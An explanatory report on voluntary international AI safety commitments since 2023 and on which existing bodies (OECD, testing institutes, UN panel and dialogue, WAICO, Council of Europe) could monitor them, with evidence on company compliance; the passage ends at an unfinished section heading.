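# Permanent secretariats and steering committees for monitoring international AI commitments

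## What has been promised about AI, and what would a standing body do about it?

International AI commitments are public promises by governments and companies about how they will develop, test and oversee artificial intelligence. Most current ones date from October 2023 or later. The most specific ones cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability at a given time. They are voluntary, and no court or treaty can enforce them. No standing body has the general task of checking whether the signatories keep them.

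Such a body would need staff and someone to direct them. A secretariat is the paid staff who run an international body or process from day to day. A steering committee is the small group of members that sets the body's priorities and directs the secretariat between full meetings. How much either could achieve depends a good deal on how the signatories worded their promises, since it is hard to check whether a vague promise has been kept.

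### The promises in order

The Group of Seven (G7), a group of large, rich democracies, acted first by two days. On 30 October 2023 it issued a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI, listed on the European Commission's website as the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). The full text, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, contains eleven actions. Developers should test their systems before and after release, publish a transparency report for every significant new system, share information about incidents, and protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run). They should also watch for dangers including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves.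 Any company, university, charity or public agency may endorse the code. The G7 governments also promised to develop proposals for monitoring tools with the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich economies.

The AI Summit Series, which is intergovernmental, began on 1 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on a joint text there, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories "resolve" to work together on identifying the risks of frontier AI, to build national policies suited to those risks, and to support an international network of safety research. They accept that their approaches may differ with national circumstances. They only "encourage" companies to be open about their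 plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities.

Companies made promises in their own name at the second summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in Seoul in 2024. On the opening day, 21 May, the UK government announced that sixteen had signed up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that four more joined in February 2025: Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) calls the commitments the first agreement to include advanced AI companies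 from so many parts of the world.

The central Seoul promise was that companies would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, lists eight commitments. Each company will assess risks across a model's life, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. If nothing can bring the risk back below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also promised to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in judging whether they follow their frameworks.

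The governments' own promises at Seoul were looser. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), countries recognised that a model able to evade human oversight could pose severe risks, and they committed to work with companies on safeguards.

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Seoul signatories' frameworks were due by then, but the hosts had widened the programme well beyond safety, with tracks on the future of work and on innovation and culture. The governments' joint statement listed broad priorities for inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it.

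India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. By March, 92 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, according to the South Centre, a policy research organisation of developing countries. The declaration covers seven themes, including wider access to AI resources and energy-efficient systems, and the South Centre describes its language as aspirational. In a separate document, companies commit to advancing understanding of how people use AI in practice and to strengthening testing across languages and cultures. Participating companies are to report progress through existing channels, such as the voluntary reporting framework that grew out of the Hiroshima code. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

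The most recent commitment came from outside the series. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree a text. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch copy lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

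The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to create a shared public repository. Developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments committed to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. Developers and governments both promised to share information on serious incidents, including cases where people lose control of an AI system.

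### What an outsider could check

Governments made some of these promises, companies made others, and in Paris in 2026 they signed together. The wording of some promises makes them much easier to check than others.

| Commitment | Who made the promise | What an outsider could check from the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Organisations that endorse it; G7 governments, on monitoring tools | Whether an endorser has published a report for each significant release |
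| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Governments | Whether they met again in 2024 |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies | Whether a safety framework appeared by February 2025, and whether it contains thresholds |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Governments | Very little |
| New Delhi outcomes, February 2026 | Governments; companies, in two separate commitments | Whether a company has published findings on real-world use and on tests in several languages |
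| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Governments and companies | Whether the public repository exists, and whether findings appear there in one format |

Seoul is the only one of the six in which companies accepted a deadline that has since passed. Unusually, the signatories also wrote into the text that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." But a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, and the company initially decides whether either exception applies.

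The Paris Declaration's promises are harder to check. Developers agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that changed nothing after 9 November could plausibly claim to have kept this promise. The shutdown promise is much firmer, since a company either has such a mechanism or lacks one, but the company holds the evidence. Anyone could check online whether the repository exists, but it has no due date, so a monitoring body couldn't report it as overdue.

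This would matter less if the promises were treaty duties. A state that ratifies a treaty accepts an obligation under international law, and if it breaks the treaty, the other parties have a legal complaint and sometimes a court or tribunal to take it to. The Hiroshima code states on a single page that states "must abide by their obligations under international human rights law", because those obligations already exist in treaties, and that organisations "should" follow the eleven actions. Companies do not normally join treaties, so a treaty on frontier AI would reach them through the national laws that governments passed to implement it.

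The line between the two is less fixed than it looks. Velasco and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from the earlier summits, and the Paris signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Where such standards have the force of law, the law binds companies and the declaration adds little. Otherwise, a company that falls short has broken a promise, and whether it faces any consequences depends on who notices.

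### One promise, from signature to finding

When OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, it agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Around the time of the Paris summit, it published a self-report on how it had carried out its commitments. OpenAI said it had issued detailed safety reports for five frontier models, set up an internal governance structure, and made agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes, which then tested two of its models, o1-preview and o1.

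Someone outside OpenAI can confirm that the company has published a framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compiled a public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that includes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework alongside those of Meta, Naver, G42 and others. Monitoring means collecting and publishing this kind of information regularly for every signatory.

The finding is true but covers only part of the promise. The Seoul signatories also promised to act on their thresholds, and a published document is no evidence that a company ran the tests it describes or would have held a model back. Verifying that would require comparing OpenAI's account with evidence that OpenAI does not control. The two institutes' tests of o1 come closest, since government staff ran them, though under agreements that OpenAI had chosen to make. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute,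 welcomed the promise to publish frameworks but described it as "only the first step".

Accountability is a signatory's duty to explain its conduct to others who can judge it and attach consequences. In one heading of the Seoul text, organisations "are accountable" for developing frontier AI safely, but the commitment below it is to maintain *internal* accountability frameworks, with roles and resources to match, so a company that complied would be answering to itself. Under other paragraphs, companies promised to tell governments and the public more, but neither had an agreed occasion to question them or an agreed response if the answers were poor.

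If a standing body had existed in 2024, its secretariat would have kept the list of signatories and sent each of them the same questions some months before the summit. It would have compared the replies with the published frameworks, drafted a finding on each company, and given the company a chance to correct errors of fact. Before this work began, the steering committee would have decided what counts as a safety framework (for example, whether a two-page statement of principles qualifies) and how much evidence the staff should ask for. It would also have decided how to respond to a company that published nothing. The response might have been a private letter or listing, which means publicly naming members that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, does this with countries.

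A standing body could assess signatories through peer review or independent review. In peer review, members assess one another, usually using papers that a secretariat has prepared. In independent review, the assessors neither belong to nor answer to the signatory they are assessing. The source of funding matters too. Some international bodies rely on assessed contributions, which are membership payments fixed by formula, and others on voluntary contributions, which a displeased member can stop.

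The AI summits have had very little of this institutional structure. Velasco and colleagues observe that countries usually create an organisation first, by treaty or agreement, and its secretariat then convenes the meetings, as happens with the UN climate conferences. The AI summits began without such an organisation, and each host has largely set its own agenda and guest list. The simplest remedy is a troika, a working group of the previous, current and next hosts, which passes knowledge from one summit to the next without a permanent office.

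### A declaration without an office

The Paris Declaration of November 2026 is the commitment that most needs follow-up, because so much of it calls for the signatories to build things together. Someone has to define the common format for evaluation results and take charge of the shared repository. If incident reports are to serve as early warnings, someone also has to receive and read them and decide whom to alert. The signatories named no office for any of these jobs. They recognised that an existing network of government testing institutes can help make results comparable. On incidents, they went only as far as "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks teeth.

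Several of the same governments had asked for more seven weeks earlier. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission urged UN member states to look into creating a new international institution. It would set standards, make verification possible and convene governments whenever AI capabilities cross a threshold. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway endorsed both texts. Perhaps the companies or the other governments would not have accepted an institution in November, or perhaps there was no time to design one.

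It is currently hard to tell who has signed the Paris call, because the published copies differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, while the Dutch copy lists nine. Later endorsements could explain that difference, since the Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new ones. But the Canadian copy also lists ten companies, including Sakana AI of Japan, which is missing from the Dutch list of nine. The Canadian copy also omits the word "verification", which the French and Dutch copies include among the urgent priorities. A secretariat would quickly resolve these discrepancies by keeping one official text and one official list of signatories.

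## Who keeps track of AI commitments now?

Six existing or planned bodies do part of the work that a secretariat for AI commitments would do. They are the hosts of the AI summits, the OECD, a network of government testing institutes, a pair of linked UN bodies, a new organisation in Shanghai, and the conference that would oversee a Council of Europe treaty. Private groups also publish scorecards of AI companies, but no government has asked them to.

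A signatory would want to know who staffs each body, what the staff may ask, what they publish, and whether they may say that a signatory has broken a promise. Currently, none of the bodies may say this. The OECD comes closest to monitoring, because governments asked it to track use of the Hiroshima code and it publishes what companies submit.

### The summit hosts

The AI Summit Series has no staff of its own. Officials of the host government run each summit, and the next host starts again with its own officials. Velasco and colleagues proposed a more settled arrangement shortly before the 2025 Paris summit. In July 2026, they found that the series still relied on informal governance, host-driven agendas and "an ad hoc secretariat". By then governments had announced hosts as far ahead as 2028, but they have made no similar plans for following up on what they agree at the summits.

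Any government, including a summit host, can ask signatories what they have done, but signatories don't have to reply. The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul were due in February 2025, but the Seoul text did not require the French organisers to check which companies had delivered them. METR published the public list of frameworks.

Each host publishes the declarations and statements from its own summit. The summits have also produced the International AI Safety Report, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but it covers the technology and does not evaluate the signatories. Velasco and colleagues want a more durable secretariat and technical meetings alongside the large public summits.

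### The OECD questionnaire

In 2024 the G7 governments asked the OECD for "appropriate mechanisms to monitor the voluntary application and implementation" of the Hiroshima code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD was an obvious choice because it has a permanent secretariat with long experience of collecting information from governments and firms, and in 2024 it took in the Global Partnership on AI (OECD, 2024).

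Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft questionnaire, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD opened the final version on 7 February 2025, with a first deadline of 15 April. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names thirteen companies that had committed to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

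The first version had seven groups of questions, covering how an organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it discloses about its models, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it funds, and how its work serves wider human interests. Organisations answer in prose. A typical question is how the organisation defines and classifies AI risks, which a company could answer truthfully and at length without showing that it had ever delayed a release because of a risk.

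In May 2026 the OECD replaced this questionnaire with a simpler one. Version 2.0 has different questions for firms that build models, firms that build applications on them, and firms that only use AI, and it covers newer technology such as AI agents (OECD, 2026). The OECD particularly wanted more small and medium-sized firms to take part. It accepts reports at any time and invites organisations to update them every year.

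The OECD states on its reports page that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them, and that each organisation is solely responsible for the accuracy of its own. Organisations that report may appear under the framework's brand, but the OECD says this does not mean it endorses their practices or certifies that they comply with the code. An organisation could answer a question only in part, or describe a policy it had never applied, and the OECD would publish the report unchanged. The main benefit of publishing the answers is that a journalist or a rival might challenge them.

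Participation has grown modestly. The OECD's public list contains 25 reports from the first round, in 2025, and 35 from 2026 up to 19 November. Ten reports from France, which had none in the first round, account for the whole increase. They came after the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris during the French presidency of the G7. At least fifteen organisations reported in both rounds.

Many of the reporting organizations are not frontier AI developers, including RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The better measure of coverage is how many of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have also reported to the OECD. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both rounds. Amazon reported in October 2025 and had not updated its report by 19 November 2026. Google took part in the first round, according to Zawya's *OECD report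 finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Meta, Nvidia, IBM and xAI did not report in that round. Of the nine Seoul signatories based outside the United States, only Cohere of Canada has reported in either year, and no Chinese company has done so.

Even organisations that pledge to report often have not done so. When the OECD launched version 2.0, it listed organisations that had promised to complete the new questionnaire, and 55 names can be matched against its list of reports. About twenty of them had reported by 19 November. Mistral AI, Amazon and SoftBank were among those that had not. The deadline was not binding, as the OECD only encouraged organisations to report by 1 September so that it could include them in its next review. The OECD publishes the two lists separately, whereas a monitoring body would normally compare them itself and ask the remaining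 organisations when to expect their reports.

The reports also leave out much of what someone would need to judge a company. The university UDLAP in Mexico notes that they give a high-level view of a whole institution, while other kinds of documentation describe particular systems. The Hiroshima code calls for a transparency report on each significant new release, but a yearly account of the whole company cannot show whether those reports appeared. The OECD also tells organisations to leave out confidential and sensitive information. This is sensible for a public website, but the results of testing whether a model can help with biological weapons are both highly sensitive and among the best evidence that a company ran the test. UDLAP adds that the freedom to answer in different ways is both a strength and a limit of the framework. It lets a school and a frontier developer use the same form,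 but it makes their answers hard to compare.

The OECD analyses the reports as a group. Its review of the first round, published in September 2025, found that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, according to Zawya. That finding deserves some caution because it relies on unchecked descriptions by companies that chose to take part. The descriptions are fairly good evidence of what these companies consider good practice, but much weaker evidence that they follow it.

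Read plainly, the G7's request was for the OECD to monitor the code. The OECD built a system for regularly collecting and publishing self-reports, which is a large part of monitoring, but it does not assess whether anyone is keeping the commitments.

### The testing institutes

Governments do have staff in national institutes who examine frontier models directly. Several of these institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and adopted the present name in December 2025, with Britain's AI Security Institute as coordinator.

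The members run joint tests, in which several institutes give the same model the same tasks and compare their results. Two teams can reach different conclusions about the same model because of small differences in method, such as how they word the instructions or how many tools they let the model use. The institutes publish what they learn about such problems. Their findings would be useful to a monitoring body, which could hardly treat companies equally if each country measured danger in its own way.

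The network has no authority of its own to demand a model for testing. Each institute gets access through an agreement with the developer, as the American and British institutes did with OpenAI, or through whatever powers its national law provides. China, where several of the Seoul signatories are based, was not a founding member of the network.

Testing a model is also different from checking whether a developer has kept a promise. Suppose an institute finds that a new model gives substantial help to someone planning a cyberattack. Whether the developer has broken its Seoul commitment depends on the threshold in its safety framework, the safeguards it has added, and whether it went ahead with the release. Someone has to compare the test result with the framework and judge whether the developer kept its commitment. The institutes have much of the skill needed, but the governments behind the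 network have not asked it to make these judgments.

### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN's two AI bodies have by far the widest membership behind them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss policy. The General Assembly set their terms of reference on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. Neither body covers weapons or other military uses, and a late draft of the resolution, the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), limited both to "the non-military domain".

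The Panel has forty expert members, who serve in a personal capacity. On the day of the vote, 潘 (2025), in *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制*, reported that the UN Secretary-General would find them through an open call for nominations and that the Panel would submit annual reports to the Dialogue. The Panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026 and has begun to publish shorter papers on single themes. Its task is to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI without prescribing policy. It therefore has no signatories to question. It could report that a certain safeguard rarely works, but it would not name the companies that rely on it.

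The Dialogue held its first session over two days in Geneva in July 2026, after months of consultations on several continents. Two ambassadors, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, chaired it. The session did not review earlier promises. The UN invited voluntary written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and civil society, on subjects ranging from access to computing power to open-source software. It directs enquiries to a Joint Secretariat.

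The Dialogue's main product was an 18-page summary by its two chairs, published on 8 September. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, argues that the Dialogue gets its legitimacy from including every country on formally equal terms, but that this breadth makes it hard to go beyond the minimum they all accept. The chairs' summary supports this argument, since they reported that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Governments that disagree about whether new institutions should exist are unlikely to let one judge them soon.

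The ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Like the summits, this process changes its leadership each time, although UN staff can carry knowledge from one session to the next. The new chairs have a harder task than the first pair. According to Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must hold negotiations among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the UN's wider digital agreement, the Global Digital Compact, in September 2027. A government that wanted the UN to follow up AI commitments could raise it there, but countries that never made those commitments would have to support the idea, or at least not object.

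### The organisation in Shanghai

China has proposed a separate body with a treaty, a headquarters and a secretariat of its own. On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

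Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, gives the most detailed account of the agreement. The agreement creates only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. Every member state sits on the Council, which meets in full once a year, elects a chairperson and makes the decisions. No smaller steering committee directs the staff between those meetings, although the Council may set up subsidiary bodies. Any state can join. Companies cannot, but they may donate money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services.

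The Council is to decide by consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of those could pass a decision. A minority could not automatically block a proposal to review members' conduct, unlike in a body that decides only by consensus.

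But none of the organisation's stated functions suggests such a review. Magliveras lists them: matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, building skills, coordinating strategies and technical standards, encouraging open-source work, promoting global governance alongside the UN, and cooperating with other organisations. The agreement also confines it to civilian AI. Chinese officials have told prospective members that joining will not bring "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on a country's AI development, as 孙 and 周 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*. The officials named cooperation on skills and access as the first priority, so that developing countries share in the benefits. This cooperation is probably the main attraction for many signatories, and a monitoring role might put some of them off.

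The organisation does not fully exist yet. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Four days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the then 38 founding members to do so. The agreement comes into force after three ratifications. Magliveras thinks that number is dangerously low, because two of three members would make a quorum, and a single vote could settle a matter if the other member present abstained. A low threshold lets the staff start work early, but it also means that very few countries, certainly including the host, may make the first decisions about what the Secretariat is for.

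### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only one of these arrangements that would oblige anyone to report. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union, calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Countries outside Europe may join. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all signed on the day it opened for signature in September 2024.

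According to ENSURED, a research project on global governance, the convention imposes legal obligations on the states that ratify it, but negotiators made compromises to reach consensus. One compromise, important for frontier models, lets each state decide whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or to deal with companies by other measures. The treaty also exempts activities that protect national security. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it only partly overlaps with the promises companies made in Seoul.

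A Conference of the Parties, made up of every state that has joined the treaty, handles the follow-up. Council of Europe staff would support it. Each state must report to the conference within two years of joining, and again after that, on what it has done to carry out its duties concerning public bodies and private companies. The conference chooses the format of these reports. It may also hold public hearings, help settle disputes, and recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty. This would give it more means of monitoring than any of the other five bodies has, though the treaty does not provide for an independent inspector or a formal finding that a state has failed to comply.

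None of this had begun by late August 2026, when Magliveras wrote that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the convention and none had ratified it. The treaty comes into force at least three months after five states have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Even if five states had ratified within days of Magliveras's article, it could not have come into force before 1 December. The EU has been slow to ratify. In June 2025, the European Commission sent member governments a proposal that the EU join, which included *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025).

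Governments put the firmest reporting duty in an agreement that they have been slow to bring into force. They accepted the OECD framework much more readily, which imposes no obligations on governments and is voluntary for companies.

### The jobs that nobody does

| Body | Who staffs it | What it may ask | What it publishes | May it judge compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Summit Series | Officials of each host government | Anything, but nobody has to answer | Declarations and joint statements | No |
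| OECD reporting framework | The OECD's permanent secretariat | A voluntary questionnaire, for organisations only | The answers, unchecked, and periodic reviews of them | No |
| International Network | National testing institutes | Nothing in its own name; members use agreements or national law | Findings from joint tests | No |
| UN Scientific Panel | Forty experts, with UN support | Nothing; it reviews existing research | Annual reports and thematic papers | No |
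| UN Global Dialogue | Two chairs, new for each session, and a Joint Secretariat | Voluntary written submissions | A summary by the chairs | No |
| WAICO | Its own Secretariat, once the treaty is in force | No reporting duty among its stated functions | Nothing yet | No, though its Council may create new bodies |
| Council of Europe conference | Council of Europe staff, once the treaty is in force | A report within two years of joining, then further ones | Nothing yet | It could recommend how states should apply the treaty |

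Nobody keeps a complete register of who has promised what. Finding out what Microsoft has committed to since 2023 would require checking at least the OECD's list, the Seoul text and the Paris Declaration, each published by a different office. METR's list covers only safety frameworks. About thirty-five organisations pledged to fill in a questionnaire and were still missing from the OECD's list six months later. Nobody had to explain why, because no one is responsible for following up on late replies.

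The larger gap is in verification. The OECD holds companies' reports about themselves, and the testing institutes hold some evidence that the companies do not control, but nobody is responsible for comparing the two. Even if a comparison showed that a company had released a model that exceeded its own danger threshold, no organization could publish that finding on behalf of the governments that witnessed the promise, or summon the company to respond.

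Governments' promises get even less attention than companies' promises. The OECD does not send its questionnaire to governments, and the Council of Europe's reports would cover only treaty duties. To learn whether Norway or Sierra Leone has opened the whistleblower channel it promised in the Paris Declaration, someone would have to ask each government.

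## Have AI companies and governments kept their promises?

Companies have kept some of their promises, mostly those to publish a document, and have fallen short on others. For many promises, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has kept them. No official body judges compliance, so the evidence comes from academics, charities and journalists, who rely mainly on what companies choose to publish. The scores they give companies therefore measure openness as well as conduct.

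### The White House commitments

The first comprehensive study covers eight voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made to the White House in July 2023, shortly before the Hiroshima code. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect their model weights, and to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks.

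Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on the eight commitments, which they split into thirty yes-or-no indicators using the White House's own wording. They counted only evidence the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. A company got one point for each indicator this evidence showed it had met. Two of the researchers separately made all 480 judgments and agreed on 363 of them, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers blame the commitments' wording for many of the disagreements, which were common enough that the promises are probably too vague.

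The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple did worst with 13%, or four indicators, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
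| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and got full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | All sixteen described what their models can do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with government |
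| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the risks listed |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights by either of the two averages that Wang and colleagues give for this commitment. The averages differ because the data company Palantir scores zero in their text but gets full marks in their table.

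On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a new set of voluntary commitments at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Five of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia) had also signed in 2023; the sixth, xAI, had not. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies should report what they have done about each commitment six months after making it, which would be the end of March 2027 for the new set.

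### What silence should count for

A scorer has to decide what to do when a company has published nothing on a promise. Suppose public evidence shows that a company meets five of ten indicators and fails one, and there is none on the other four. If the scorer counts missing evidence as failure, the company gets five out of ten, or 50%. If the scorer leaves those four out, the company gets five out of six, or 83%. Its true record could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how many of the four it met.

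Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on an indicator whether it had published nothing or had published something inadequate. This gives companies a reason to publish. If indicators without evidence were left out instead, a company could report one success, hide everything else and score 100%. But the rule also makes Apple's 13% easy to misread. Apple's documents showed that it had met four indicators, which is not evidence that it broke the other 26 promises. The totals don't separate the two kinds of zero, so nobody can use them to calculate a score that leaves out missing evidence. The researchers did release their reasons for all 480 scores, which someone could use to separate them. A monitoring body could avoid the problem by reporting separately how many promises each company had met, had broken and had published no evidence about.

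Promises that do not apply to a company raise a similar problem. Four of the thirty indicators covered labelling, and a company that made no audio or image models still got full credit for them, which added 13 percentage points to its score. Without those four indicators, every such company would have scored lower unless it had met all the others.

Wang and colleagues set out several reasonable objections that companies have to this sort of scoring. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have fulfilled the other seven without publishing anything. Describing how it protects its model weights might help someone steal them. Some information is also not the company's alone to release, because it has shared it with governments or other firms. A few commitments made little sense for some signatories, such as asking companies that mostly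 don't develop models to protect model weights.

The security objection is a good reason to withhold details but a much weaker reason to say nothing. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats without explaining how it works. It is also true that companies never explicitly promised to publish. But if a company doesn't publish, the public has to take its word, and companies can give themselves too much credit. Meta counted the documents it publishes about its models as information sharing, although the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was publicly available. Salesforce cited its payments to outsiders who find security flaws, but it did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

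### Safety frameworks after Seoul

It is much easier to check whether a company has published a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories promised to do by February 2025. In March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks from the twenty signatories. An undated list by METR names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, but none of the three Chinese ones had.

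METR's December 2025 edition of the same report again counted twelve. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026. It did not assess the other six companies that had none in METR's count, so at most eighteen of the twenty could have published by then, sixteen months after the deadline.

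A published framework may also omit elements the company promised to include, such as danger thresholds and a commitment to stop if a model's risks exceed them. METR listed which frameworks contain each element, and the result below combines those lists.

| Test | Signatories that pass, out of twenty |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | 12 |
| The framework also sets capability thresholds | 9 |
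| It also has conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 |

The six are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is still a lenient test, because METR checked whether each element was present and did not grade its strength. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, was stricter, concluding in February 2025 that most of the sixteen original signatories had failed some part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which are both among METR's twelve. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) was far more detailed, applying 65 criteria to each of twelve companies. Such detailed criteria are useful for improving a framework, but a company can miss many of them without breaking a promise, because the Seoul text contains only eight commitments.

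Companies also set their own thresholds, so a company with a lenient threshold can keep its promise more easily than one with a strict threshold. A scorer who checks only for compliance will rate the lenient company at least as highly. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 did not fix this because, as Stanciuc reported, it contains no shared risk limits.

### When a company rewrites its framework

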